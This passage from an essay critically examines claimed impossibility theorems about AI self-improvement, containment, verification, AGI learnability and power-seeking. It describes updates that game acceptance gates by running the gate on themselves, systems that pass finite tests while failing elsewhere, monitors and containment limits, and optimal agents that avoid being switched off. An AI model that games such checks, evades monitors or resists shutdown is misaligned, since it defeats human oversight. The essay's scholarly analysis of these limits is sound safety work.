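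*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) applies the theorem to an automated gate that decides whether an AI system should adopt a proposed update. A perfect gate would accept every real improvement and nothing else. But an update can run the gate on itself, then perform badly if accepted and well if rejected, so any gate that always reaches a decision is wrong about that update. Making the gate random doesn't help. If a random gate were right at least two-thirds of the time on every update, a program could go through all the gate's possible coin tosses and return the more probable answer. That program would be a perfect gate, which the first argument rules out.

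A time limit removes this problem too. Suppose the gate tests each update for at most T steps. The gate itself takes longer than T, so an update that runs the gate can't finish in time and scores zero. Among a fixed number of proposals, the gate can then find an improvement whenever there is one, but it measures improvement only within the time limit.

The previous section mentioned that developers can prevent decline by keeping a new model only when it does better on a reliable test. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that pass such a test while the system gets worse. In an example with ten tasks, the first version solves them all, but too slowly for the test, so it scores 0. Each update makes the system solve one task quickly and fail another completely. After five updates, the system scores 5 but can solve only five of the tasks.

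This is a proof of decline under self-modification that doesn't rely on self-reference. It shows that such a series exists, but not that developers are likely to encounter one. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally testing with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss. They also write that their impossibility theorems don't rule out self-improvement.

### Trusting a successor

An agent might refuse to rely on tests and insist on proof. Suppose it takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same system. To approve the successor, it has to prove for every action a that

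if T proves that a is safe, then a is safe.

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 rules this out in general. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states the theorem for any system at least as powerful as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers. If such a system proves "if X is provable, then X", it also proves X. So the agent can establish the line above only for actions that it can already prove safe. It would have to examine everything the successor might do, which defeats the purpose of building a successor. T also can't prove the principle for all statements at once, because that would include the case where X is "0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem T would then prove that 0 = 1.

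Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and named it the Löbian obstacle. It also affects an agent that rewrites itself. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that such an agent can't even affirm that the reasoning it uses before the change is sound.

An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker system. Let T₁ consist of T₀ and an axiom that everything T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₅ can approve one that uses T₄, which can approve one that uses T₃. Each generation can prove less than the one before, and the line ends after five successors because the agent that uses T₀ can't approve anyone by this method. That agent doesn't fail; it carries on with its work without building a successor.

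Even this decline isn't inevitable. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to construct an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify the next by proof and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. Others have changed the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about their own reasoning, and presents two that avoid the problem. The inconsistency is in the logics theorists use to describe agents, so it doesn't show that a working agent would collapse.

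An agent can also accept uncertainty. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that AI's recent successes came after the field shifted from logic to statistical learning. It adds that a proof about the outside world is no more reliable than a statistical calculation, because the proof also rests on assumed probabilities. An agent that accepts a 99.9% chance that its successor is safe doesn't need the step that Löb's theorem rules out. But the risks add up over a line of successors, as errors do over a long task.

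### Containment and the halting problem

Checking an AI from outside also has limits. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues show that no program can always decide whether an AI will harm humans. Suppose a checker Harm(R, D) gives the right answer for every program R and every input D. For any program T and input I, they write a program called HaltHarm, which runs T on I in isolation and then carries out an instruction called HarmHumans. HaltHarm does harm exactly when T stops on I, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

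The proof is sound, but it covers arbitrary programs. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that R can simulate any program, that D can include any program's input, and that R's language contains the HarmHumans instruction. These assumptions aren't enough, because a system could satisfy them and still never use HarmHumans. For example, it could simulate whatever program it receives and print "done" if the simulation ends. "No harm" would then be the right answer for every input. The conclusion also requires that the AI's harmful actions depend on the results of arbitrary computations, which doesn't follow from its ability to carry them out.

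Alfonseca and colleagues also define containment strictly. A control strategy has to stop the AI whenever it would do harm and let it act otherwise, so a strategy that blocks everything doesn't count, even though it prevents all harm. They do discuss complete isolation, but object that it would mean giving up the AI's benefits.

HaltHarm is easy to control. A monitor can let it run and cut it off when it reaches HarmHumans, so nobody needs to know in advance whether T will halt. Real harm isn't labelled like this, and a monitor may well detect it too late. That is a serious problem, but the halting problem doesn't cause it.

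Alfonseca and colleagues use tiny programs to show how hard prediction can be. The busy beaver is the machine that writes the most symbols among all simple Turing machines that have a given number of states and eventually stop. The five-state record holder wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and at the time of their paper, nobody had managed to analyze about 40 other five-state machines. They thought that judging a superintelligence must be harder still. In 2024, an online collaboration settled all the remaining five-state machines with a proof checked by Coq. The six-state case is still open, but those 40 or so machines could all be analyzed even though the general problem is undecidable.

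The title of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, turns a limit on perfect checkers into a forecast. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the argument doesn't preclude practical work on safety. The paper itself is more careful than its title. It points out that people use smartphones every day without proof that an app won't start a nuclear war, and acknowledges that computability theory can't settle whether a superintelligence would be similarly safe in practice.

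### Safety after an update

Gumbau Mezquita asks a further question in the June 2026 paper on verifying AGI: if a system is safe now, can anyone determine whether it will still be safe after it modifies itself? Let Φ be an update rule that turns each program x into a successor Φ(x). Theorem 7 of the paper states that no program can decide, for every x, whether x and Φ(x) have the same status, both safe or both unsafe. It has these conditions:

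- A program that never answers anything is unsafe, and so is its successor.
- At least one safe program has an unsafe successor.
- Programs that behave identically have successors that behave identically.

Under these conditions the theorem follows from Rice's theorem, but the last condition is strong. Two neural networks with different weights can give the same outputs, and the same further training can then change them in different ways. The theorem therefore does not cover training in general.

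Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that no algorithm can tell, for a system already known to be safe, whether its next version will be safe. This doesn't follow. In the paper's own example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the update makes it answer only the input 0. Every successor is therefore unsafe, so the right answer is always "no". No algorithm can decide whether the original program was safe, but the conclusion is about systems already known to be safe.

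The conclusion does hold for some update rules. Suppose programs take and return whole numbers, and a program is safe if it returns a number on input 0. The update turns a program into one that, on input y, runs the old program on y + 1 and adds 1 to the result. The new program is safe exactly when the old one returns a number on input 1. Knowing that the old program returns a number on input 0 doesn't help determine this, so no algorithm can decide, for every safe program, whether the updated version is also safe.

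The same rule refutes a stronger claim in the paper, that persistent certification is possible only once a system's behaviour stops changing. A system's first version could always return 0, its second always 1, its third always 2, and so on. No two versions behave alike, yet a one-line proof shows that all of them are safe. Gumbau Mezquita could fairly object that a program which only counts is not general, but that would save the claim only if its proof used the system's generality, which it doesn't.

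Another theorem in the paper concerns a verifier that examines finitely many inputs at each stage and approves the system if it finds no fault. A system that behaves well on exactly those inputs and badly on all others will always pass. The theorem is correct, but it requires a system that matches the tests. If testers pick inputs at random after the system is finalised, a system that fails on 1% of inputs has about a 0.004% chance of passing 1,000 tests, though rarer faults can still get through. The theorem also applies only to verifiers that observe behaviour, and a verifier that reads the code can sometimes check infinitely many inputs at once.

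Gumbau Mezquita also argues that one AGI can't solve the problem by supervising another, because a supervisor able to judge a general system must be just as general and so needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. The proof assumes that every supervisor also modifies itself. A proof checker doesn't modify itself, but it can still check proofs about far more complicated programs if it is given the proofs.

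### Building systems that can be checked

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that nobody can verify an arbitrary AI. They conclude that developers should instead build systems from a finite set of components with a proven property, combining them only by operations that preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems.

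Halting is the simplest example, since stacking layers that always finish gives a network that always finishes. Another example is a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. Its raw output might be 3 or −2, which can't be probabilities. If the last step is a sigmoid function, which maps every number to one between 0 and 1, the output is always a valid probability, whatever the weights are. The output filter from the same team's earlier paper works similarly.

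Gumbau Mezquita replies that the difficulty remains even if systems halt and have finite size. Checking one finite system is possible in principle, but a self-modifying AI needs a guarantee for every finite configuration it might turn into. Gumbau Mezquita relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no program can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures. These structures can be any finite size, so a search through all of them never ends.

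Real hardware does have a limit, so the search eventually ends, though perhaps not soon enough. Ten objects and one relation between pairs of them already allow 2¹⁰⁰ structures, or about 10³⁰. The theorem also concerns arbitrary statements, whereas Melo and colleagues consider systems that come with a proof. If every update adds only approved components in approved ways, the guarantee holds after any number of updates, without a search through the configurations.

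Defenders of the impossibility results answer that such systems won't be general enough. Alfonseca and colleagues write that formal verification has worked for restricted programs, such as train schedulers, but won't work for a superintelligence that takes the state of the world as its input. They think that problems such as epidemics and climate change require such a machine. Gumbau Mezquita lists the limits that particular safeguards impose. For example, requiring an agent to prove that an action is safe before taking it rules out safe actions whose proofs are too long, and a short planning horizon keeps the agent from considering distant consequences.

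How much generality a restricted design loses depends on the property it guarantees. Guaranteeing that a program halts loses very little, since a time limit of a hundred years excludes no task whose result anyone could wait for. Guaranteeing useful safety properties loses much more. The sigmoid guarantees that the cat detector returns a valid probability, but not that it recognises cats. Nobody has a set of components that provably never harm people, or even an agreed definition of harm that a program could apply to each output. A filter that approves every bank transfer of up to $1,000, one at a time, lets an agent move a million dollars in a thousand transfers. So restricted designs escape the theorems, but mostly for properties much simpler than safety in the everyday sense.

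### Uncertified and unsafe

A limit on what anyone can certify in general does not show that a particular system will fail. Some authors move from the first claim to the second within a sentence or two. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, argues that if complete verification is unachievable, then no containment mechanism can be foolproof, and calls the containment problem "fundamentally unsolvable". But a containment mechanism may never fail even if nobody can prove that it won't. Haider also recommends monitoring and human oversight, which make sense whether or not that inference is valid.

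*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, a 2026 paper that Zenil co-wrote, uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. The theorems imply that no method can predict the behavior of every program such a system could run, but the programs it actually runs may still be predictable. For example, an ordinary computer can run any program that fits in its memory, yet its behavior is predictable while it runs a program that only prints 0.

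Gumbau Mezquita, who makes the strongest claims about certification, accepts the distinction and concludes that whether a particular system ever goes wrong is an empirical question that no universal theorem can answer in advance.

Sometimes we can know that a machine will be safe for decades even if nobody can certify that it will be safe forever. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a machine checks a billion even numbers per second, in order, and launches a missile if it finds an exception. Nobody today can certify that it will never launch. But mathematicians have checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding an exception, so the machine will not launch for at least 63 years.

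## Disputes over what counts as a proof

Critics of the theorems on undecidable safety mostly accept the proofs and question what follows from them. In other disputes, critics deny that anyone has proved the stated conclusion. One such dispute concerns *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, in which van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". A problem is intractable in this sense if no method always solves it in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n. At n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, and one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

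### Learning to act like a person

Van Rooij's team imagines an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build an AI from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it. The data contain no errors, and Dr. Ingenia can use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

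Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of behaviours that would be human-like in situation s, and n is the length of the situation's description. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the chance that a randomly picked behaviour is human-like in s. The program therefore only has to beat chance by a small margin ε(n), such as 1/n, and the learning method only has to find such a program some of the time.

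The proof that even this is intractable uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces strings of n bits, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The question is which. The two cases could hardly be more different, but Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that no efficient method can always tell them apart, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. Van Rooij's team shows how a fast learning method would solve the puzzle:

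1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
2. Run the learning method on samples from the source to get a program.
3. Test the program on new samples.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
5. Answer "perfect" if that program does noticeably better than chance, and "chance" if it doesn't.

Since no fast solution to the puzzle exists, they conclude that no fast learning method exists either.

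Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to the first step. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to learn human behaviour, but the puzzle allows any source of labelled strings that a fast program can generate, and the proof requires the method to work on all of them. A method that learns human behaviour perfectly might fail on the puzzle's strings, so its existence wouldn't contradict Hirahara's result. The switch is easy to miss because the disputed paper uses the letter D for both the human data and the arbitrary source.

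Guerzhoy tries to show that something must be wrong with the proof by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The argument is otherwise unchanged, so it would also imply that learning to classify those photographs is intractable. Yet neural networks have done this well since 2012. With another substitution, the proof would imply that learning to tell whether a picture is mostly dark or mostly bright is intractable.

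The theorem's bar is so low that a trivial program can do what the theorem supposedly rules out. Suppose a behaviour is a typed reply of up to 100 characters. Nearly all strings of that length are gibberish, so a random one has practically no chance of being human-like. A program that always types "I don't know" does much better, because people often say this. If the reply fits 1% of situations, the program beats chance by about one percentage point. When ε(n) is 1/n, that margin is enough once a situation takes more than 100 bits to describe. The theorem can be correct only because it is about arbitrary sources, for which no such shortcut exists.

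Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling one logic puzzle hard because it belongs to a hard family. In one such family, each puzzle lists conditions of the form "at least one of these three statements is true" and asks whether all the conditions can hold together. Nobody knows a fast method that solves every puzzle of this kind, but one exists for puzzles whose conditions each mention only two statements. A proof that learning human behaviour is hard would have to show that human behaviour is among the hard cases.

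### Can the proof be repaired?

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that the theorem gives a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because real engineers have worse data and a harder job than Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. But while the proof makes the problem easier in some respects, it also makes it harder by discarding everything that makes human behaviour regular, so the result isn't a bound on the real task.

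According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij thinks it matters that the source can't be completely arbitrary, since a fast program must be able to generate it. That condition excludes very little. A fast program can generate gibberish that no person would produce, or labels made with a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input in a way that nobody can practically reverse.

A better defence starts from van Rooij and colleagues' point that people with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation. If so, human behaviour might include examples of arbitrary algorithms, some of which no learner could work out. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory, so they write down intermediate steps, and seeing those steps makes a learner's task easier. Guerzhoy also argues that if the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a code, failing to predict the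 coded message is no sign of inferior intelligence. Finally, Guerzhoy suggests that people may only ever use algorithms that already exist as computer code, or ones close to them, in which case a learner could find the code in its training data. These replies don't prove that human behaviour is learnable, but a repaired proof would have to address them.

Such a proof would also have to account for inductive biases, the built-in assumptions that lead a learner to prefer some explanations over others. The first networks to succeed on ImageNet had a design suited to natural images, which made those images much easier to learn. Nobody knows whether equally helpful biases exist for human behaviour as a whole.

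Van Rooij's team also argues from experience that AI systems seem human-like in casual tests but not in rigorous ones, as the theorem predicts. The failures are real, but a system with too little training would also fail rigorous tests.

In a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) credits van Rooij's team with stating its claim formally, which let critics find the exact point where the proof goes wrong. Guerzhoy also argues against the claim itself. If physical processes on Earth produced people who use language, and producing such creatures is intractable, then either an absurdly unlikely event happened or the usual conjectures about intractable problems are false. This argument is less convincing. Intractability concerns how the effort needed to solve a problem grows with its size, so one success at one size, after billions of years on a whole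 planet, doesn't contradict it. But Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that AGI is possible, and agrees with van Rooij's team that nobody has shown it to be inevitable.

### Existing and possible mathematics

Landgrebe and Smith's case against AGI concerns models of the brain. William Rapaport sets it out step by step in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*. In shortened form, it runs:

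1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain's cognitive system in software.
3. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
4. No such model of a complex system is possible.
5. AGI is therefore impossible.

To support the fourth step, Landgrebe and Smith point out that the behaviour of a complex system depends on more than the last step or two, and that averaging over space and time loses information about it. They conclude that no statistical model can fit it. The dependence on earlier steps is a weaker obstacle than it may seem, because a model can take a longer history as its input. A language model's next token, for example, can depend on something thousands of tokens earlier.

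Rapaport's main objection is to the wording of the fourth step. In several places, Landgrebe and Smith write that no "existing" form of mathematics or "known" type of model can adequately model the brain. Their conclusion also requires that no other kind of mathematics is possible, which they don't prove. They list three kinds of logic that computers can handle, and Rapaport names three more, including relevance logic, which AI researchers at his and Smith's university had worked on for some 40 years. The omission shows how easily one can mistake a list of familiar options for a complete one, though it doesn't show that a suitable model of the brain exists.

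The problem of squaring the circle shows what a stronger argument would look like. For over two thousand years, people tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a compass and an unmarked ruler. Their failures did not prove the task impossible, since someone might still have found a method. In 1882, Ferdinand von Lindemann proved a fact about the number π that rules out every such construction, including those nobody had thought of. This was possible because the permitted tools were exactly specified. Archimedes had already squared the circle with a spiral, which the compass-and-ruler rules do not allow. Landgrebe and Smith would need a similarly exact description of every model a computer could run, and a proof that none of them is good enough.

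Rapaport also asks why the model has to be so good. He distinguishes emulating a system, which means reproducing its inner workings in detail, from simulating it, which only requires the same outward behaviour. He thinks most AI researchers want simulation. There is also no standard human brain to copy. People vary widely in intelligence, and a machine would only have to fall somewhere within their range.

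Prediction may not be necessary either. Nobody can predict how a die will land, but it is easy to make another die that behaves the same way. Similarly, a machine could hold a conversation without predicting exactly what any particular person would say. Landgrebe and Smith treat mastery of language as necessary and sufficient for AGI, and doubt that adequate training data for it could exist. Today's language models learned from text to hold long conversations without a model that predicts people accurately, though it is debatable whether this counts as mastery.

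Landgrebe and Smith demand that self-driving cars have the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. Rapaport replies that human drivers aren't perfect, and that what matters is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents in total than people do. Imperfect models might still cause more accidents than people, especially in unusual situations. That is a reasonable hypothesis, and accident statistics could test it.

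### Proofs in an unfamiliar language

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen argue that no method can control AGI well enough to keep it safe for people in the long run. By AGI they mean machinery that learns, acts in many domains, and makes its own replacement parts without human help. To stay safe, such machinery would have to detect conditions around it, model them, simulate the effects of its actions, compare those effects with its goals, and correct any deviation. Ellen argues that every step in this loop is incomplete, because sensors and computers can track only a tiny part of what the machinery does to the world.

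Some of the untracked effects will happen to help the components that cause them survive or multiply, so those components will become more common, much as useful genes do. Machines and people need different conditions. Chip production requires melting silicon at over 1,400 °C, and computers run best in the cold, while human bodies need temperatures between these extremes. Landry and Ellen conclude that the machinery will gradually change the planet until people can't live on it. They call this process substrate-needs convergence and consider human extinction certain in the long run. Landry estimates it would take less than 500 years.

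Ellen's public summary leaves out the formal reasoning, partly to spare readers its "esoteric analytic language". Ellen also warns against rejecting a proof because it looks strange. To prove the incompleteness theorems, Gödel had to invent a way of encoding statements about proofs as statements about numbers. The theorems undermined David Hilbert's programme for the foundations of mathematics, and Ellen says he never accepted them. By this reasoning, an outsider might have proved years ago that nobody can control AGI, without the experts noticing.

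Ellen is right that new notation or an unknown author doesn't make a proof invalid. But Gödel's new language made his argument easier to check, because he defined every term and other logicians could follow each step. John von Neumann derived the second incompleteness theorem himself within three months of hearing about the first. A 1939 textbook with Hilbert's name on the cover gave a detailed proof of the second theorem. If Landry's reasoning is a proof, other people should be able to learn its language and confirm it in the same way.

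Critics have had trouble getting that far. One reader asked Ellen what exactly the system has to detect and correct, and what kind of feedback loop the argument involves. The reader also thought that a sufficiently intelligent AI with the right goals would foresee the danger and act differently. Ellen replied that no AI can foresee all the effects of its own components, and that the burden of proof lies with anyone who claims such machinery could be safe. Given the stakes, that seems right for people who want to build it. But someone who claims to have proved that safety is impossible also bears a burden of proof, and an opponent's lack of a safety proof doesn't meet it.

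Ellen acknowledges that the argument depends on whether less control is possible than is necessary. Incomplete control can be enough. For example, a thermostat keeps a room's temperature steady while tracking hardly any of the air molecules. Ellen considers temperature a misleading example because the machinery would alter countless other conditions that nobody could monitor. A proof would then have to identify at least one of those conditions and show that disturbances to it outpace corrections.

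Suppose machines push some vital quantity off by d units a year, and controls remove a fraction c of the total deviation each year. The deviation then settles at d/c, just as the systematic error settles in Zenil's training loop, and people survive if they can tolerate that much. Without estimates of d, c and the tolerance, the argument doesn't determine whether people survive.

The claim of certainty also needs a time scale. A constant extinction risk of one in a million per year makes extinction certain over infinite time but amounts to only 0.05% over 500 years. Ellen says the theory would treat the long term as infinite, while the period that matters in practice is decades to centuries. A proof about that period needs to include the yearly rate of risk.

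The same reader suggested that error-correcting codes could keep an AI's successors practically free of corruption, leaving selection almost no variation to act on. Ellen objected that a code that repairs flipped bits won't detect a harmful pattern in what a network has learned. Both are right about what such codes do. The remaining dispute is over how often harmful variants appear and how many of them inspections would miss, and neither side provides figures.

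### A theorem about optimal agents

Most objections to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, concern how people use it. The paper is about agents that escape control rather than collapse, but it is an unusually clear case of readers claiming more than a valid theorem proves.

Suppose an agent can either let itself be switched off or stay on and then move to state A, B or C. A reward function assigns a number to each of the four final states, and an optimal policy reaches the state with the highest number. If exactly one state has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, there are four possible reward functions, and the agent stays on under three of them. If staying on gave access to 99 states instead of three, the agent would stay on under 99 of the 100 possible reward functions. The general theorem covers more complicated reward functions by shuffling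 their rewards among the states. Under certain symmetry conditions, keeping more options open is optimal for at least half of the shuffled versions.

The theorem doesn't by itself show that trained AI systems will probably resist being switched off, though people have cited it as evidence for this. It counts reward functions, and developers don't choose those at random. Even if 99 of 100 reward functions favour staying on, a developer may use the one that doesn't. Trained systems are also not optimal, so they may not find strategies that an optimal agent would use.

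The count also depends on how one describes the rewards. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons at each of three moments. Pressing one of them first switches off the agent's machinery, and later presses then have no effect. If rewards depend only on the machinery's final state, staying on leaves more options. If they can depend on the whole sequence of presses, neither first press has an advantage, because four sequences begin with each button.

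Turner has become a sharp critic of this use of the paper. In 2022, he argued that reward changes a network's behaviour during training but doesn't necessarily become the network's goal. He has since written that he sometimes imagines retracting the paper so that it can't mislead people into treating optimal policies as a guide to what training produces.

Turner also tried to remove the weakest assumption. In 2022, he and Prasad Tadepalli proved a similar result for "retargetable" agents, meaning roughly that changing some setting can redirect them from a small set of outcomes to a larger one. This covers many agents that are far from optimal, but applying the result still requires evidence that training picks settings in a way that resembles the theorem's shuffling.

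The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined agents with randomly chosen desires and also found a bias towards choices that leave more options open. He concluded that such biases are at best weak support for predictions of catastrophe. The theorem may still be a good reason to test whether trained agents resist being switched off, but the evidence would have to come from those tests.

### From theorem to headline

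*The Problem with "Mathematically Proven" Claims About LLMs*, an essay from Web Directions, a conference organiser for web developers, describes how formal results typically get stretched beyond what they prove. Someone proves a theorem about an extreme version of a claim because that version is easy to treat mathematically. Bloggers and journalists then repeat the conclusion without its assumptions and add a memorable phrase that makes it sound like a law of nature. The essay's examples include Zenil's theorems, Sikka and Sikka's bound, and a 2024 paper by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli on why language models must hallucinate.

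Xu and colleagues count every failure to reproduce the output of a computable function as a hallucination. Their proof requires only that a program can list all the models in question. They define a function whose answer to the first question differs from the first model's, whose answer to the second differs from the second model's, and so on. A program can compute this function by running the models, but every model gets at least one answer wrong.

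This is a worst-case result, and its definition of hallucination is broad enough to include a pocket calculator failing on a number too long for its display. Xu and colleagues exempt models that receive information about the right answers from sources other than training examples. Web Directions points out that this exemption covers much of current practice, in which models search documents and run code. The essay also cites a 2025 reply in which Suzuki and colleagues argue that hallucinations can be inevitable but so rare that they hardly matter.

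The essay recommends asking what the author modelled, which assumptions the proof needs, whether real systems satisfy them, and whether the author rejects the strong reading. These are good questions, but the essay also assumes that the proof is almost certainly correct. That assumption is too generous, since Sikka and Sikka's proof doesn't establish their theorem and Zenil has withdrawn parts of his original argument. The essay also puts most of the blame on people who popularise research, but van Rooij's team put its unconditional claim in the abstract, so a journalist who repeated it would have reported the paper accurately.

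The Swedish logician Torkel Franzén examined many older misuses of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem in *Gödel's Theorem: An Incomplete Guide to Its Use and Abuse* (2005). The theorem applies only to formal systems, but people have applied it to the Bible, for example, which has no formal axioms or rules of proof. Franzén also explained that even where the theorem applies, it guarantees gaps only in the system's arithmetic, so a physical theory could be incomplete in this sense and still answer every question about stars.

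Arguments against AI often use Gödel's theorem in a similar way. Guerzhoy finds two claims behind them: that no computer can produce human-level language, or that producing it isn't a computational process at all. Gödel's theorem is not about human language or people, so both claims need additional premises.

### What an analogy can support

Many of the uses that Franzén criticised are analogies, which can be useful if nobody mistakes them for proofs. Teachers often compare electric current to water in a pipe. The comparison suggests that a thinner wire will carry less current, which is true when the voltage and the material stay the same. It also suggests that current will pour out of a cut wire, as water pours out of a cut pipe, which is false. It took experiments to show which suggestion was true.

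An analogy starts to count as evidence when both cases share the mechanism that produces the result. The reader who called the central step of Schlereth's entropy paper a metaphor was in effect asking for a shared mechanism. Model collapse and genetic drift both involve random sampling from the previous generation, so the formula geneticists use for the loss of diversity also applies to a model that copies the frequencies in its samples.

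The analogy with genetic drift still has to be tested for each new system. Drift alone should do less damage as samples grow. But the beam search that Shumailov's team used favours common text whatever the sample size, a bias that a geneticist would call selection. A forecast based on drift alone could therefore have underestimated the loss.

Ellen compares the search for controllable AGI to the centuries of attempts to build a perpetual motion machine. Those machines fail because they would have to violate conservation of energy, a law that physicists have tested in many experiments. For the comparison to support the same verdict on AGI, Ellen would have to find an equally strict law limiting control and show that every safe AGI would break it. Without such a law, the comparison suggests only that a long-unsolved problem may have no solution. Ellen concedes that flying machines also once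 seemed impossible.

The comparison with natural selection is more promising, because researchers could study the proposed mechanism on a small scale. They could let simple programs copy themselves with occasional errors in a simulated world, and add an inspector that deletes harmful variants. If Landry and Ellen are right, variants the inspector can't recognise will spread and eventually ruin the conditions it is supposed to protect. If better inspection kept those conditions stable for as long as the simulation ran, the claim that control must fail would need another argument.
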